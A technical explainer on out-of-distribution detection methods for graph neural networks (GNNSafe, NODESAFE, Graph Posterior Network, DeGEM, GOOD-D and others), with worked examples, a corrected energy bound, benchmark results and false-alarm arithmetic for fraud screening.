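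Adding links directly between the provisional test nodes would be simpler, but it would reinforce any wrong guesses. In the team's comparison, that version did worse than adding links among randomly chosen training nodes. GRASP still depends on the classifier's confidence, so if a new type of fraud gets a 99% score, GRASP will count it among the provisional ID nodes.

Averaging also removes contrasts between a node and its surroundings, which may be informative. *Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection Goes Neighborhood Shaping* instead proposes a score that measures how much the classifier's outputs vary among linked nodes, which it calls the "level of turbulence". This suits networks where outputs in familiar neighbourhoods consistently vary a little or consistently vary a lot. Cai and colleagues point out that local variation can also reflect ordinary differences among in-distribution nodes.

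### Does training lower the energy of familiar nodes?

Averaging can only help if the original energies contain a useful signal. Wu and colleagues argue that they do, because training a classifier "will overall decrease the energy" of ID nodes. The standard training loss for a node with the correct class $y$ is

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x) = -\ell_y - E(x)$$

The loss does not determine the energy, because adding a constant $s$ to every logit raises $\ell_y$ by $s$ and lowers the energy by $s$, which leaves the loss unchanged. For example, a node with logits 1 and 2 and a node with logits 11 and 12 both have a loss of 0.31 when the second class is correct. Their energies are −2.3 and −12.3, so a threshold of −3 flags the first node and accepts the second.

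The argument for a downward trend looks at the direction of training instead. A small training step raises the correct logit and lowers the others. If the step acts on the logits directly and has size $\eta$, the correct logit rises by $\eta(1 - p_y)$ and every other logit falls by $\eta p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$. The energy then changes by about

$$\Delta E \approx \eta\Big(\sum_c p_c^2 - p_y\Big)$$

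With two classes, the energy change is negative when the correct class has a probability above 50% and positive when it is below. An account with a 73% probability for the correct class loses 0.12$\eta$ of energy, while one with 27% gains 0.34$\eta$. This training therefore lowers the energy of nodes that the classifier gets right and raises it for those it gets wrong.

A real GNN uses the same weights for all its nodes, so a training step that improves the prediction for one node also changes the logits of others and may lower the energies of OOD nodes. The argument supports the claim that training tends to lower the energies of ID nodes, but it doesn't establish that OOD nodes will have higher energies than ID nodes, which a detector needs.

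Wu and colleagues use the free constant themselves. In GNNSafe++, a version that also trains on known OOD nodes, they add a penalty whenever an ID node's energy is above one limit or an OOD node's energy is below a second, higher limit. For the Twitch test, the known OOD nodes came from the English network. They prove that the penalty need not conflict with accurate classification, which holds only because the classification loss does not determine the energy. The proof takes the best classifier and adds a constant to each node's logits, which moves the energy to where the penalty requires it without changing the class probabilities.

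### NODESAFE's two penalties

An undetermined constant is more harmful when a detector averages scores. If an ID node happens to have an energy of −40, GNNSafe moves an OOD neighbour with an energy of −1 and no other links to −20.5. *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) introduces NODESAFE, which adds two penalties to the training loss to discourage such extreme values.

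The first concerns the norm of each node's logits, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The second concerns their plain sum. Each penalty divides the variance across nodes by the mean:

$$L_{\text{bound}} = \frac{\text{variance of the norms}}{\text{mean norm}} \qquad L_{\text{uniform}} = \frac{\text{variance of the sums}}{\text{mean sum}}$$

If two nodes have logits (1, 2) and (11, 12), their norms are 2.2 and 16.3, so the first penalty is 5.3. Their sums are 3 and 23, so the second penalty is 7.7. If training subtracts 10 from both of the second node's logits, both penalties drop to zero and the class probabilities stay the same.

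The penalty on the sum raises or lowers all of a node's logits by the same amount, which changes the energy but not the classification. The penalty on the norm changes each logit in proportion to its size, so it also affects the classifier's confidence. In the standard settings, the norm penalty has 999 times the weight of the sum penalty. Removing the norm penalty made detection much worse, while removing the sum penalty made it somewhat worse.

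The formula for the second penalty has a flaw as printed. Logits can be negative, so the mean sum can also be negative, and the penalty would then decrease as nodes differ more. An implementation has to prevent this, for example by dividing by the absolute value of the mean sum.

### A bound that fails

Yang and colleagues also state limits on the energy. According to their Proposition 3.3, if every node's logits have the norm $M$, then

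$$\log C - \frac{M}{\sqrt{C}} \;\le\; -E \;\le\; \log C + \frac{M}{\sqrt{C}}$$

The upper limit is wrong. With two classes and logits of (10, 0), the norm is 10 and the stated upper limit is 0.69 + 7.07, or about 7.8. The actual negative energy is

$$\log(e^{10} + e^{0}) \approx 10.0$$

The proof uses Lagrange multipliers, which find points where a quantity stops changing, to search for the largest possible value. One such point is where all logits are equal, and the proof treats it as the maximum. For two classes, this is correct only if the norm is below about 1.4. At a norm of 10, equal positive logits of 7.07 give a much lower value than logits of 10 and 0.

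The mistake affects typical cases, because training pushes a classifier towards unequal logits. It also grows with the number of classes. With 15 classes and a norm of 10, the stated limit is 5.3, but a node with one logit of 10 and the rest at zero has a negative energy of 10.0.

A looser limit does hold. No logit can exceed the norm, so the sum of the exponentials can't exceed $Ce^M$, and therefore

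$$-E \le \log C + M$$

For the example, this gives 10.7. The proposition's lower limit is correct. Equal norms therefore keep energies within a finite range, as NODESAFE requires, but the range is wider than the proposition states.

If all nodes have the same norm and the same sum, then with two classes they also have the same energy. A norm of 10 and a sum of 10 allow only (10, 0) and (0, 10), which have equal energies. With three classes, the energy can still differ. For example, (10, 0, 0) and (6.67, 6.67, −3.33) have the same norm and sum, but their energies are −10.0 and −7.4.

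Reducing the variation within each group does not guarantee that their averages differ. Yang and colleagues suggest this as one reason NODESAFE gained little when the OOD nodes were newer papers, whose energies were close to those of older papers.

### Turning densities into evidence

Graph Posterior Network avoids the free constant by estimating how densely the training data fill each region. Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Posterior Network*, designed it to distinguish a node with conflicting evidence from a node with hardly any. It has four steps:

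1. A small neural network turns each node's own features into a short list of numbers, without using any links.
2. A separate density model for each class estimates how common such a list is in that class. The method multiplies the density by a fixed budget to get a pseudo-count, roughly the number of similar examples the model has seen.
3. The pseudo-counts spread through the graph by personalised PageRank. Each node receives a weighted average of all nodes' counts, with weights equal to the chance that a random walk that keeps restarting from that node will be at each of the others.
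4. The model adds one to every class's count and divides by the total to get probabilities.

The table shows the last step for three accounts, before any counts have spread.

| Account | Counts for ordinary and fraud | After adding one | Probability of fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known type of fraud | 8 and 90 | 9 and 91 | 91% | 100 |
| Familiar but ambiguous | 49 and 49 | 50 and 50 | 50% | 100 |
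| Unlike anything in training | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 50% | 2 |

Low total evidence suggests that a node is unfamiliar. An ambiguous account and an unfamiliar one can have the same predicted probability of fraud, but only the unfamiliar one lacks evidence. When the evidence is based on a density, raising the density around the training data lowers it elsewhere, because it must add up to one over all possible inputs. Stadler and colleagues prove that for a node without neighbours, scaling up the features almost always makes the evidence fall towards zero, whereas logits can grow.

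The spreading step can hide a strange node. Suppose the third account gets a weight of 0.2 and its neighbours, all like the first account, share the remaining 0.8. Its counts become 6.4 and 72, so its total rises from 2 to about 80, and the model gives it a 91% probability of fraud. As with the scores that Fuchsgruber and colleagues compared, the totals before spreading are better for finding strange features, while the totals after spreading are better for finding linked members of a new class.

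When the team ranked the papers in a citation network by total evidence, the most uncertain papers were different before and after spreading. Before spreading, the papers with the least evidence often had odd abstracts, such as a report number and a date with no summary. After spreading, 78 of the 100 most uncertain papers were outside the network's largest connected part.

The neighbours' evidence can also give the right answer for a node with corrupted features, so withholding that answer may be unnecessary. Stadler and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes neighbours have similar uncertainty and offers no guarantees for OOD nodes close to the training data. They also note that the first network may drop features that are irrelevant to the known classes, in which case the density models never receive them.

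### Sets of probabilities

Credal GNNs give each class a range of probabilities instead of a single number. "Credal" refers to a set of beliefs that all fit the evidence. In *Credal Graph Neural Networks*, Tolloso and Bacciu (2025) replace the classifier's last layer with one that outputs the midpoint and half-length of an interval for each class.

Suppose the midpoints for ordinary and fraud are 1 and 2 and both half-lengths are 1. The intervals are then 0 to 2 for ordinary and 1 to 3 for fraud. The lowest probability of fraud pairs the bottom of its interval with the top of the other, and the highest does the reverse:

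$$\frac{e^1}{e^1 + e^2} \approx 27\% \qquad \frac{e^3}{e^3 + e^0} \approx 95\%$$

If both half-lengths were zero, the answer would be the usual 73%.

The detector then calculates entropy, which measures how evenly probabilities are spread. With two classes, entropy is 1 bit for an even split and 0 for certainty. The range from 27% to 95% includes 50%, so the highest entropy is 1, and the lowest, at 95%, is about 0.28. The difference of 0.72 measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. The lowest entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data and remains even in the most certain prediction in the range.

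Message passing can blur the difference between a node and dissimilar neighbours, so the new layer receives the node's original features and its representation after every round. This helps in graphs with low homophily, where later rounds may have mixed several classes.

Training uses distributionally robust optimisation, which aims to keep errors low when the data differ from the training sample. But a trained layer outputs the intervals' half-lengths, and nothing in the formula makes the intervals widen far from the training data. Graph Posterior Network, by contrast, has a theorem that covers extreme features, at least for nodes without neighbours.

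A user also has to choose which type of uncertainty to use. In Tolloso and Bacciu's tests, epistemic uncertainty worked better for this design on the smaller low-homophily graphs, and aleatoric uncertainty worked better on the larger ones. A bank can't tell in advance which will work better on its own network without OOD accounts to test on. The tests were also transductive, so the training graph contained the nodes from the missing classes.

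### Fitted energies and generated outliers

DeGEM trains a network specifically to assign energies instead of taking them from a classifier. As Cai and colleagues describe it, an encoder gathers information from several links away and turns each node into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. A second network gives each embedding $h$ an energy, which defines a probability density:

$$p(h) = \frac{e^{-E(h)}}{\int e^{-E(h')}\,dh'}$$

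Here the denominator covers all possible embeddings, rather than the classes for a single node as in softmax. Lowering the energy in one region alone therefore makes other regions less probable, which changes the training loss. Adding the same constant to every embedding's energy still doesn't affect the loss, but this is harmless because the ranking of nodes stays the same.

DeGEM can't calculate the integral exactly, so it draws samples from the model. It does this by making a long series of small random changes to an embedding, favouring changes that lower the embedding's energy. Training then lowers the energy of real nodes' embeddings and raises the energy of the samples. If a region with no real nodes' embeddings has low energy by mistake, samples gather there and training raises the energy there.

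An earlier method, EnergyDef, generates artificial nodes together with their links. DeGEM's embeddings can change in small steps, whereas a link is either present or absent. DeGEM's score also doesn't depend on a node's neighbours having similar energies, which makes it better suited to low-homophily graphs than GNNSafe. DeGEM can still miss a difference that the encoder has discarded. Cai and colleagues also warn that background statistics, which are patterns common to familiar and unfamiliar inputs, can influence scores based on likelihood.

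GOLD, the method of Wang, Qiu and colleagues, also makes artificial embeddings but uses them as examples of what to reject. A generator learns to imitate the embeddings of ID nodes. A detector then learns to give the real embeddings low energy and the generated ones high energy. Training the detector also changes the real embeddings, so the generator has to adapt, and training alternates between the two.

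GOLD therefore gets some of the benefit of GNNSafe++ without needing real OOD nodes. Its success depends on how closely the generated outliers resemble the ones that appear later. The image classifier that learned to reject cups but not hamsters had the same problem. Artificial accounts similar to those of current customers may help a bank's detector recognise a slightly altered fraud but not an entirely new kind of business.

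### Whole graphs

When each input is a whole graph, such as a molecule, a detector has no neighbouring inputs to average over. It has to identify unusual atoms, unusual arrangements and unusual combinations of the two. *GOOD-D* (2022) presents a method that learns to do this without class labels, so a laboratory could train it on a library of molecules whose effects nobody has measured.

GOOD-D produces different descriptions of each graph without altering the graph itself. During training, it learns to match descriptions of the same node or graph and distinguish them from descriptions of others. It also sorts graphs into groups and learns a prototype, or typical example, for each group. A new graph gets a matching error for its nodes, another for the graph as a whole, and a score for how poorly it fits the prototypes.

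These errors have different scales, so the full version of the method standardises them before adding them up:

$$s = \frac{s_{\text{node}} - \mu_{\text{node}}}{\sigma_{\text{node}}} + \frac{s_{\text{graph}} - \mu_{\text{graph}}}{\sigma_{\text{graph}}} + \frac{s_{\text{group}} - \mu_{\text{group}}}{\sigma_{\text{group}}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the error at each level. Suppose a molecule has a node error of 1.2, where the average is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.1, and a graph error of 5, where the average is 4 and the standard deviation is 2. The node error counts for 2 and the graph error for only 0.5, although the graph error is 1 above its average and the node error only 0.2.

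A molecule made of common atoms in a new arrangement could have ordinary node errors but a high graph error. Summing the errors across levels can also miss an unusual graph. If the error at one level is four standard deviations above average and the errors at the other two are each two below, the sum is zero and the graph looks typical.

Diffusion models offer another approach. During training, noise gradually corrupts known molecules and a network learns to remove the noise. The simplest detector corrupts a new molecule, has the model restore it and measures how much the result differs from the original. Familiar molecules should come back nearly unchanged. But restoring each molecule takes many steps, so screening a library of millions is slow.

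PGR-MOOD does most of the work of detecting unfamiliar molecules in advance. According to Cai and colleagues, it disturbs a trained diffusion model to make it generate out-of-distribution molecules, then uses the model to create prototypes close to the in-distribution molecules and far from the generated outliers. It then only has to measure how similar a new molecule is to these prototypes.

That measure, Fused Gromov–Wasserstein similarity, finds the best match between two molecules' atoms based on both the atoms' features and their connections. For example, comparing atom types alone can't distinguish ethanol from dimethyl ether, because each has two carbon atoms, one oxygen and six hydrogens. But their connections differ, since the oxygen is at one end of the carbon chain in ethanol and between the two carbons in dimethyl ether.

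In a molecular complex, such as a drug bound to a protein, a familiar drug can sit in an unfamiliar position while all the atom types and chemical bonds stay the same. A diffusion model can detect this only if it learns the atoms' three-dimensional coordinates as well as the atom types and bonds.

Sometimes a detector should ignore part of a shift, such as a change in the data's source. GDDA, another method in the survey by Cai and colleagues, separates the features that determine a graph's class from those that only reflect its source. It then uses diffusion to generate artificial examples of known classes from new sources, which the detector learns to accept, and of unknown classes, which it learns to reject. A hospital would need this kind of detector to keep using a model after buying a new scanner.

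### Data needs and detectable shifts

The choice of detector depends partly on what data an operator has. None of the methods in the table needs real OOD examples for training, although GNNSafe++ and a similar version of NODESAFE can use them.

| Detector | What it needs | Shift it could notice | Where it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GNNSafe** | A trained classifier and the test nodes' links | Linked groups of nodes that fit no known class | Lone OOD nodes among ID neighbours |
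| **GRASP** | The same, plus links between training and test nodes | The same, including in some low-homophily graphs | OOD nodes that the classifier labels confidently |
| **NODESAFE** | Labelled ID nodes and a new training run | The same as GNNSafe, with fewer extreme scores | OOD nodes whose average energy is close to that of ID nodes |
| **Graph Posterior Network** | Labelled ID nodes | Strange features before counts spread; linked new classes afterwards | Changes in features that the known classes don't depend on |
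| **Credal GNN** | Labelled ID nodes and a new training run | New classes, including in low-homophily graphs | Inputs for which the learned intervals stay narrow |
| **DeGEM** | ID nodes and their links | Rare combinations of features and surroundings | Differences that the encoder discards |
| **GOLD** | ID nodes; it generates its own outliers | Nodes similar to the generated outliers | Nodes unlike any generated outlier |
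| **GOOD-D** | Unlabelled ID graphs | New parts or arrangements within a graph | Graphs whose high and low errors cancel out |
| **PGR-MOOD** | ID molecules and a trained diffusion model | New atoms or patterns of bonds | OOD molecules that resemble an ID prototype |

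## How well do the detectors perform in tests?

On some standard tests, the best detectors rejected about three-quarters of out-of-distribution (OOD) nodes while accepting 95% of in-distribution (ID) ones. On a test that changes one property of the graph at a time, the same detectors did little better than guessing. Part of the difference comes from where each test places its OOD nodes.

### The standard node benchmark

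Wu and colleagues designed a set of tests for GNNSafe, and later papers reuse them. The table shows the version that Yang and colleagues used for NODESAFE. In the first four networks, the nodes are scientific papers, the links are citations and the model predicts each paper's subject.

| Network | Size | OOD nodes |
|---|---|---|
| **Cora** | 2,708 papers, 5,429 links | Altered copies of the network, or three of its seven subjects |
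| **Citeseer** | 3,327 papers, 4,732 links | Altered copies, or two of its six subjects |
| **PubMed** | 19,717 papers, 44,338 links | Altered copies, or one of its three subjects |
| **ogbn-arxiv** | Papers from 1960 to 2020 | Papers from after 2017 |
| **Twitch** | 1,912 to 9,498 users per regional network | Spanish, French and Russian users, after training on German ones |

The three smaller networks have no obvious outsiders, so the researchers create some. The structure test replaces the citations with random links, the feature test blends the papers' features at random, and the new-class test leaves some subjects out of training. The random links come from a stochastic block model, which divides the nodes into groups and links each pair with a probability that depends only on their groups.

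The structure and feature tests turn a whole copy of the network into OOD data, so every OOD node has only OOD neighbours. The same is true of the foreign Twitch users. This helps the averaging in GNNSafe and NODESAFE, because no ID neighbour can make an OOD node look ID. The tests don't cover cases such as a lone money mule among honest customers. An operator could probably also detect a whole network of random links from simple statistics, without scoring any node.

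### What NODESAFE gained

The next table gives FPR95, where lower is better and guessing gives 95%. Each cell lists GNNSafe's result, then NODESAFE's, for the versions trained without OOD examples.

| Network | Structure test | Feature test | New-class test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 73.2% → 25.6% | 38.9% → 23.1% | 30.8% → 29.4% |
| Citeseer | 74.7% → 57.9% | 68.8% → 42.5% | 36.5% → 29.3% |
| PubMed | 44.6% → 23.8% | 33.9% → 22.0% | 36.5% → 25.0% |

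Yang and colleagues' headline result is a 28.4% reduction in FPR95 on the structure test. This is the mean gap in percentage points:

$$\frac{47.5 + 16.8 + 20.8}{3} \approx 28.4$$

The reduction is larger as a proportion of GNNSafe's errors, at about 44%. But the gain depends heavily on the test. For new classes, the mean gain is under 7 points, and on Cora it is only 1.4. The classifier can't give the right answer for new classes, so this smaller gain matters more for safety than the headline figure.

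Results also vary between networks, so a high score on one is weak evidence of how well a detector will do on another. Wu and colleagues had tested on a network of Amazon products and one of computer scientists, which Yang and colleagues replaced with Citeseer and PubMed. GNNSafe's AUROC was above 97% in all six tests on the Amazon and computer scientist networks, compared with 87.5% on Cora's structure test. The energy score without averaging reached 98.5% on the Amazon structure test but only 71.7% on Cora's.

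Detectors designed for images often failed completely. One of them, ODIN, accepted every OOD node in all nine tests on the small citation networks. Another, which measures how far a node's representation lies from each class average, accepted over 97% of OOD nodes in all three structure tests, which is worse than guessing.

### A good average can hide a failure

On Twitch, NODESAFE reduced the average FPR95 from 76.2% to 47.0%. The results for the three countries are far apart.

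| OOD users | GNNSafe | NODESAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 94.0% | 25.8% |
| French | 90.8% | 24.9% |
| Russian | 44.0% | 90.2% |

NODESAFE caught three-quarters of the unfamiliar users from two countries but only a tenth of those from Russia. It accepted twice as many Russian users as the older method did. An operator who knew only that it caught about half of all unfamiliar users on average would be unaware of this difference between countries.

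Adding real OOD examples to the training removed this weakness. The version of NODESAFE that also trained on English users accepted fewer than 8% of the users from each of the three countries. This is encouraging for an operator who already has some examples of the shift it expects. It is weaker evidence about shifts the operator did not expect, because the English users came from the same site and, like the test users, differed from the German users by region.

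The detectors did worst on the arXiv test, which is the closest to normal operation, where a model trained on past data receives new cases every month. GNNSafe accepted 87.0% of the later papers and NODESAFE accepted 84.3%. Detection improved somewhat as the papers got newer, with NODESAFE accepting 87.3% of those from 2018 and 80.1% of those from 2020. Training on papers from 2015 and 2016 as known OOD examples reduced the overall figure to 75.2%.

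The classifier used with NODESAFE predicted the correct subject for only 51% of the familiar arXiv papers. A detector that correctly accepts 95% of these papers therefore still lets through wrong subject predictions for nearly half of them. Graph Posterior Network has no arXiv result because it ran out of memory on a 24-gigabyte graphics card. A large bank's payment network would require even more memory.

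The most recent improvement is TIDE, which *What Information Matters?* introduced in 2026. TIDE trains one network on features and links together, a second on features alone and a third on links alone. Penalties reduce the overlap in the information the three store, so the first network should mainly capture how features and links fit together. Its output is used as the detection score. Across seven datasets, the paper reports that TIDE improved FPR95 by up to 34% over strong earlier detectors, with competitive accuracy on familiar nodes. The 34% is the best case, so the typical gain is smaller.

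### Changing one thing at a time

Several properties change at once between the regional Twitch networks. Cai and colleagues tried to separate the effects of such changes in the late-2026 version of their survey. They generated networks of 1,200 nodes with three equally large classes, 16 features per node and about 12 links per node. The features of node $i$ are

$$x_i = 3e_{c} + r_i v + \epsilon_i$$

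where $e_c$ is a direction that belongs to the node's class and $r_i$ is a hidden role, either +1 or −1, which shifts the features along another direction, $v$. The last term, $\epsilon_i$, is random noise that varies more in one direction than in the others.

They then chose half the nodes of each test network at random and changed them in one of four ways:

- **Feature shift:** They rotated the direction in which the noise varies most by 45 degrees. The noise has a variance of 4 in that direction and 1 in a second one, and after the rotation it has a variance of 2.5 in both.
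- **Structural shift:** They rewired links so that the chosen nodes became more likely to have neighbours with the same hidden role.
- **New classes:** They rotated the class directions by 60 degrees, towards directions that no known class uses.
- **Combined shift:** They applied the feature and structural shifts together.

The team tested six graph detectors and two simple scores, plain softmax confidence and energy. They ran each test on ten sets of networks in each of three settings. On average, 17%, 33% or 67% of a node's neighbours belonged to its own class, depending on the setting. The tests were inductive, meaning that the test networks were separate from the training networks.

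For the feature, structural and combined shifts, every method's average AUROC was between 48.9% and 51.5% in every setting, about the same as guessing. With thresholds that accepted 95% of ID nodes, the methods also accepted about 94% to 96% of OOD nodes. TIDE also did about as well as guessing on the structural shift, even though that shift changes how features and links fit together, which TIDE is designed to learn.

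New classes were easier to detect, but not by much. AUROC ranged from 45.1% to 63.6%. The table gives FPR95 for each setting.

| Method | 17% same-class neighbours | 33% | 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 89.7% | 90.4% | 89.0% |
| Energy | 91.5% | 92.5% | 90.3% |
| GNNSafe | 91.6% | 92.7% | 90.4% |
| NODESAFE | 92.5% | 93.8% | 91.6% |
| Graph Posterior Network | 92.2% | 91.6% | 90.8% |
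| TIDE | 91.6% | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| DeGEM | 87.6% | 95.2% | 89.3% |
| GOLD | 96.9% | 96.6% | 91.6% |

Softmax confidence, the oldest and simplest score, did better than every graph detector in two of the three settings. Only DeGEM beat it in the third, and DeGEM's results varied widely from one set of networks to the next. NODESAFE did slightly worse than GNNSafe in all three settings, although it did better than GNNSafe on the citation networks.

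High classification accuracy did not indicate good detection. In the setting with the most same-class neighbours, the classifier used for the softmax, energy and GNNSafe scores labelled 98.4% of familiar nodes correctly, but the three scores' AUROC for detecting new classes was only 58.6% to 61.0%.

### Why a simple density model did better

Cai and colleagues also tried a statistical model that uses no neural network and ignores the links. It calculates the average features of each known class and one measure, shared by all classes, of how features vary around those averages. It gives a node a higher score when the node's features are less probable under the model. Its AUROC for detecting new classes was about 80% in all three settings. In the middle setting, it was 79.5%, compared with 61.1% for Graph Posterior Network.

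The geometry suggests why. A typical node of a known class lies 3 units along its class direction. After a rotation of 60 degrees, a typical node of the corresponding new class lies

$$3\cos 60^\circ = 1.5 \quad \text{and} \quad 3\sin 60^\circ \approx 2.6$$

units along the old direction and a new one. To distinguish the known classes, a classifier needs only the old directions, so training may discard the new one. The node then looks like a weak example of a known class. The density model keeps all 16 features, and in those the node is 3 units from the nearest known class, or three times the noise's standard deviation in most directions. The image classifier that confused dogs with cats had discarded useful information in the same way.

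The density model did worse on the feature and combined shifts. On the structural shift it stayed near 50%, because rewiring leaves every node's features unchanged. A second statistical score, which flags nodes that agree unusually well or badly with their neighbours, also failed to detect the rewiring.

### How far to trust the controlled comparison

Some of the missed shifts may be harmless. The feature shift does not alter the relation between a node's features and its class, and the rewiring doesn't change any node's class, so the right answers stay the same. A monitor meant to catch the classifier's errors could reasonably accept these nodes. The near-chance results matter if an application has to detect every change in its data, for example because a change could indicate tampering. If the application only needs correct answers, the new-class results are the ones to worry about.

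Choosing OOD nodes at random also puts graph methods at a disadvantage. Averaging relies on OOD nodes having mostly OOD neighbours. Here the nodes were chosen without regard to links, so a node's neighbours give no information about whether it is OOD, and averaging dilutes its own score. GNNSafe's averaging reduced the AUROC of the energy score from 59.9% to 57.5% in the middle setting. On Cora's structure test, where OOD nodes have only OOD neighbours, the same step raised it from 71.7% to 87.5%.

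So each test is close to an extreme. Fraudulent accounts probably fall between the two, since gang members pay one another but also deal with their victims. A bank could measure where known past frauds fall before choosing a detector.

The density model had an advantage too, because its assumptions nearly match the formula that generated the data. Real features are seldom so regular. Cora has 1,433 features and only 2,708 papers, too few to estimate reliably how every pair of features varies together. For TIDE, DeGEM and GOLD, Cai and colleagues used variants of the published code, so these detectors might do better with other settings. Even so, a density model takes little compute and is a useful baseline for checking whether a more elaborate detector performs better.

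### Whole graphs

UB-GOLD, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, compares 18 methods on 35 datasets in which each input is a whole graph. In 27 of the datasets the graphs are molecules, in four they are proteins and in four they are social networks. All the methods train on familiar graphs only, without class labels. The datasets are of four types:

- In four datasets, the graphs to detect are molecules with unexpected biological activity.
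- In 11, they belong to a class that was absent from training.
- In ten, they come from a different collection.
- In ten, they come from the same collection but differ in size, in scaffold or in the protein that the laboratory tested them against.

Eight of the methods work in two steps, first turning each graph into a list of numbers and then applying a standard outlier detector to the lists. The other ten, including GOOD-D, train a GNN for the detection task itself. Wang and colleagues conclude that the best methods perform very well across tasks and that some of the GNN methods are more accurate than the two-step ones and use fewer computing resources. They also find that graphs only slightly different from the familiar ones are harder to detect than very different ones.

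Performance varies greatly between methods even on a single dataset. One test uses molecules screened against HIV and treats molecules of a different size as OOD. OCGTL and SIGNET reached AUROCs of 96.3% and 91.9%, while GOOD-D reached 74.1%. One two-step method reached only 26.7%, so it usually rated the unfamiliar molecules as more familiar than the familiar ones. Reversing its scores would give 73.3%, but an operator would need known OOD molecules to find out that the scores should be reversed.

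Detection performance depends as much on the type of shift as on the method. On the HIV collection, SIGNET's AUROC was 91.9% when the OOD molecules differed in size, but 70.9% when they had new scaffolds. Chemists looking for new antibiotics expect to encounter new scaffolds. In the datasets that vary the protein, an OOD molecule may look entirely ordinary because the shift is in the experiment, which the graph does not describe.

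Two features of the benchmark make its results optimistic for an operator. To find the best that each method could do, Wang and colleagues tried up to 20 random combinations of settings per dataset and chose the one that did best on the test data. A laboratory can't choose settings this way for molecules it hasn't yet seen. They also found that most methods became less accurate when the training data contained some OOD graphs. A bank's record of normal customers almost certainly contains some undetected fraud, so a detector trained on it would probably be less accurate too.

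Some of the test sets are also very small. One set of toxicity data contains only ten unusual molecules, so each molecule changes the detection rate by ten percentage points. Another test has 17 familiar molecules, so no threshold can accept exactly 95% of them, and the closest options are 16 (94%) and all 17.

### One unfamiliar case in a hundred

The controlled comparison used test networks in which half the nodes were OOD, and many of the UB-GOLD datasets have the same proportion. OOD cases are usually much rarer in operation, so a larger share of flags would be false alarms.

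Suppose a bank checks a million cases, of which 1%, or 10,000, are OOD. It uses a detector with an FPR95 of 25.6%, which is NODESAFE's result on Cora's structure test. The detector catches 74.4% of the OOD cases, or 7,440. It also flags 5% of the 990,000 familiar cases, or 49,500. The share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{7{,}440}{7{,}440 + 49{,}500} \approx 13\%$$

If half the million cases were OOD, 94% of the same detector's flags would be correct at the same threshold. AUROC and FPR95 would not change, since neither depends on how common OOD cases are.

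A better detector would barely help at this threshold. A perfect one would catch all 10,000 OOD cases but still raise 49,500 false alarms, so only 17% of its flags would be correct. Results would change much more with a worse detector. If its FPR95 were 84.3%, as NODESAFE's was on the later arXiv papers, the bank would catch 1,570 OOD cases and only 3% of flags would be correct.

To reduce false alarms, the bank has to accept more than 95% of familiar cases, and it then misses more unfamiliar ones. FPR95 alone does not determine how many more, so the next table assumes that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. For an FPR95 of 25.6%, this assumption gives an AUROC of 94.8%, close to the 94.1% that Yang and colleagues measured.

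| Familiar cases accepted | OOD cases caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7,440 | 49,500 | 13% |
| 99% | 4,900 | 9,900 | 33% |
| 99.9% | 2,150 | 990 | 68% |

At the strictest threshold, most of the inputs that the detector flags are OOD, but it misses nearly four-fifths of all OOD inputs. Papers that report only FPR95 and AUROC do not give these figures. Cai and colleagues recommend instead reporting how many OOD inputs a detector rejects at the acceptance rate the application requires.

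A detector can be worth using even when few of its flags are correct. With the prices and error rates from the earlier example about reviews, checking all 56,940 flags in the first row would cost about 2.8 million and prevent losses of about 15.9 million. The difficulty is finding enough reviewers. Analysts at the Singaporean bank OCBC can investigate at most 0.5% of the cases their system scores, but this detector would flag 5.7%. An automatic checkout with no reviewers would refuse the 49,500 legitimate payments flagged by mistake.

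### Stated uses and test data

Papers on graph OOD detection often cite safety or security as their motivation, but most of their test data come from other domains.

| Source | Uses that motivate the work | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Medical diagnosis, automated driving | Scientific papers, Amazon products, co-authors, Twitch users |
| Yang and colleagues | Applications with "high-security requirements" | Scientific papers, Twitch users |
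| Wang and colleagues | Toxic molecules, brain disease, drug discovery, cyber-attacks | Molecules, proteins, social networks |
| Cai and colleagues | Payment fraud, molecular screening | Artificial networks |

Citation networks are useful for testing because they are public, the correct subject of each paper is known, and every team can repeat the same test. Payment and patient records are confidential, and a bank that published details of fraud against it would help criminals avoid detection.

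But a citation network lacks much of what makes the intended uses difficult. It has no adversary like the fraudster who adapts to whatever the bank blocks. The features of a PubMed paper describe the words it contains, so they don't test the failure that occurs when a payment is a thousand times larger than any in the training data. No one in these tests has to act on a result within 73 milliseconds. Every misclassified paper also counts the same, so the scores don't show whether a detector misses trivial errors or dangerous ones.

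The molecular datasets in UB-GOLD are closer to real use, because a laboratory could face the same shifts in size and scaffold. Their labels record which group a molecule belongs to, but not whether a model's prediction for that molecule would have been wrong or how serious the mistake would have been.

Detectors have performed less well on more realistic data than on Cora. In the heart-toxicity study by Han and colleagues, even the improved model's AUROC for detecting unfamiliar molecules stayed below 70%, and GridSFM's learned warning failed on the simulated South Carolina grid. Song and colleagues detected a shift in brain networks, but only between whole batches of patients.

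## Can their error rates be guaranteed, and do the guarantees survive an attacker?

A detector that did well in published tests can still reject too many of an operator's own customers. Statistical methods can limit how often a detector, even a poor one, rejects familiar inputs. Limiting how often it accepts unfamiliar inputs requires much stronger assumptions, and an attacker can break the assumptions behind either limit.

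### Does 90% confidence mean 90% correct?

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts $N$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy in } B_m - \text{mean confidence in } B_m\big|$$

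Suppose a fraud model makes 800 predictions with 95% confidence and gets 90% of them right, then makes another 200 with 60% confidence and gets 70% right. It is overconfident by 5 percentage points in the first group and underconfident by 10 in the second, so its ECE is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 percentage points.

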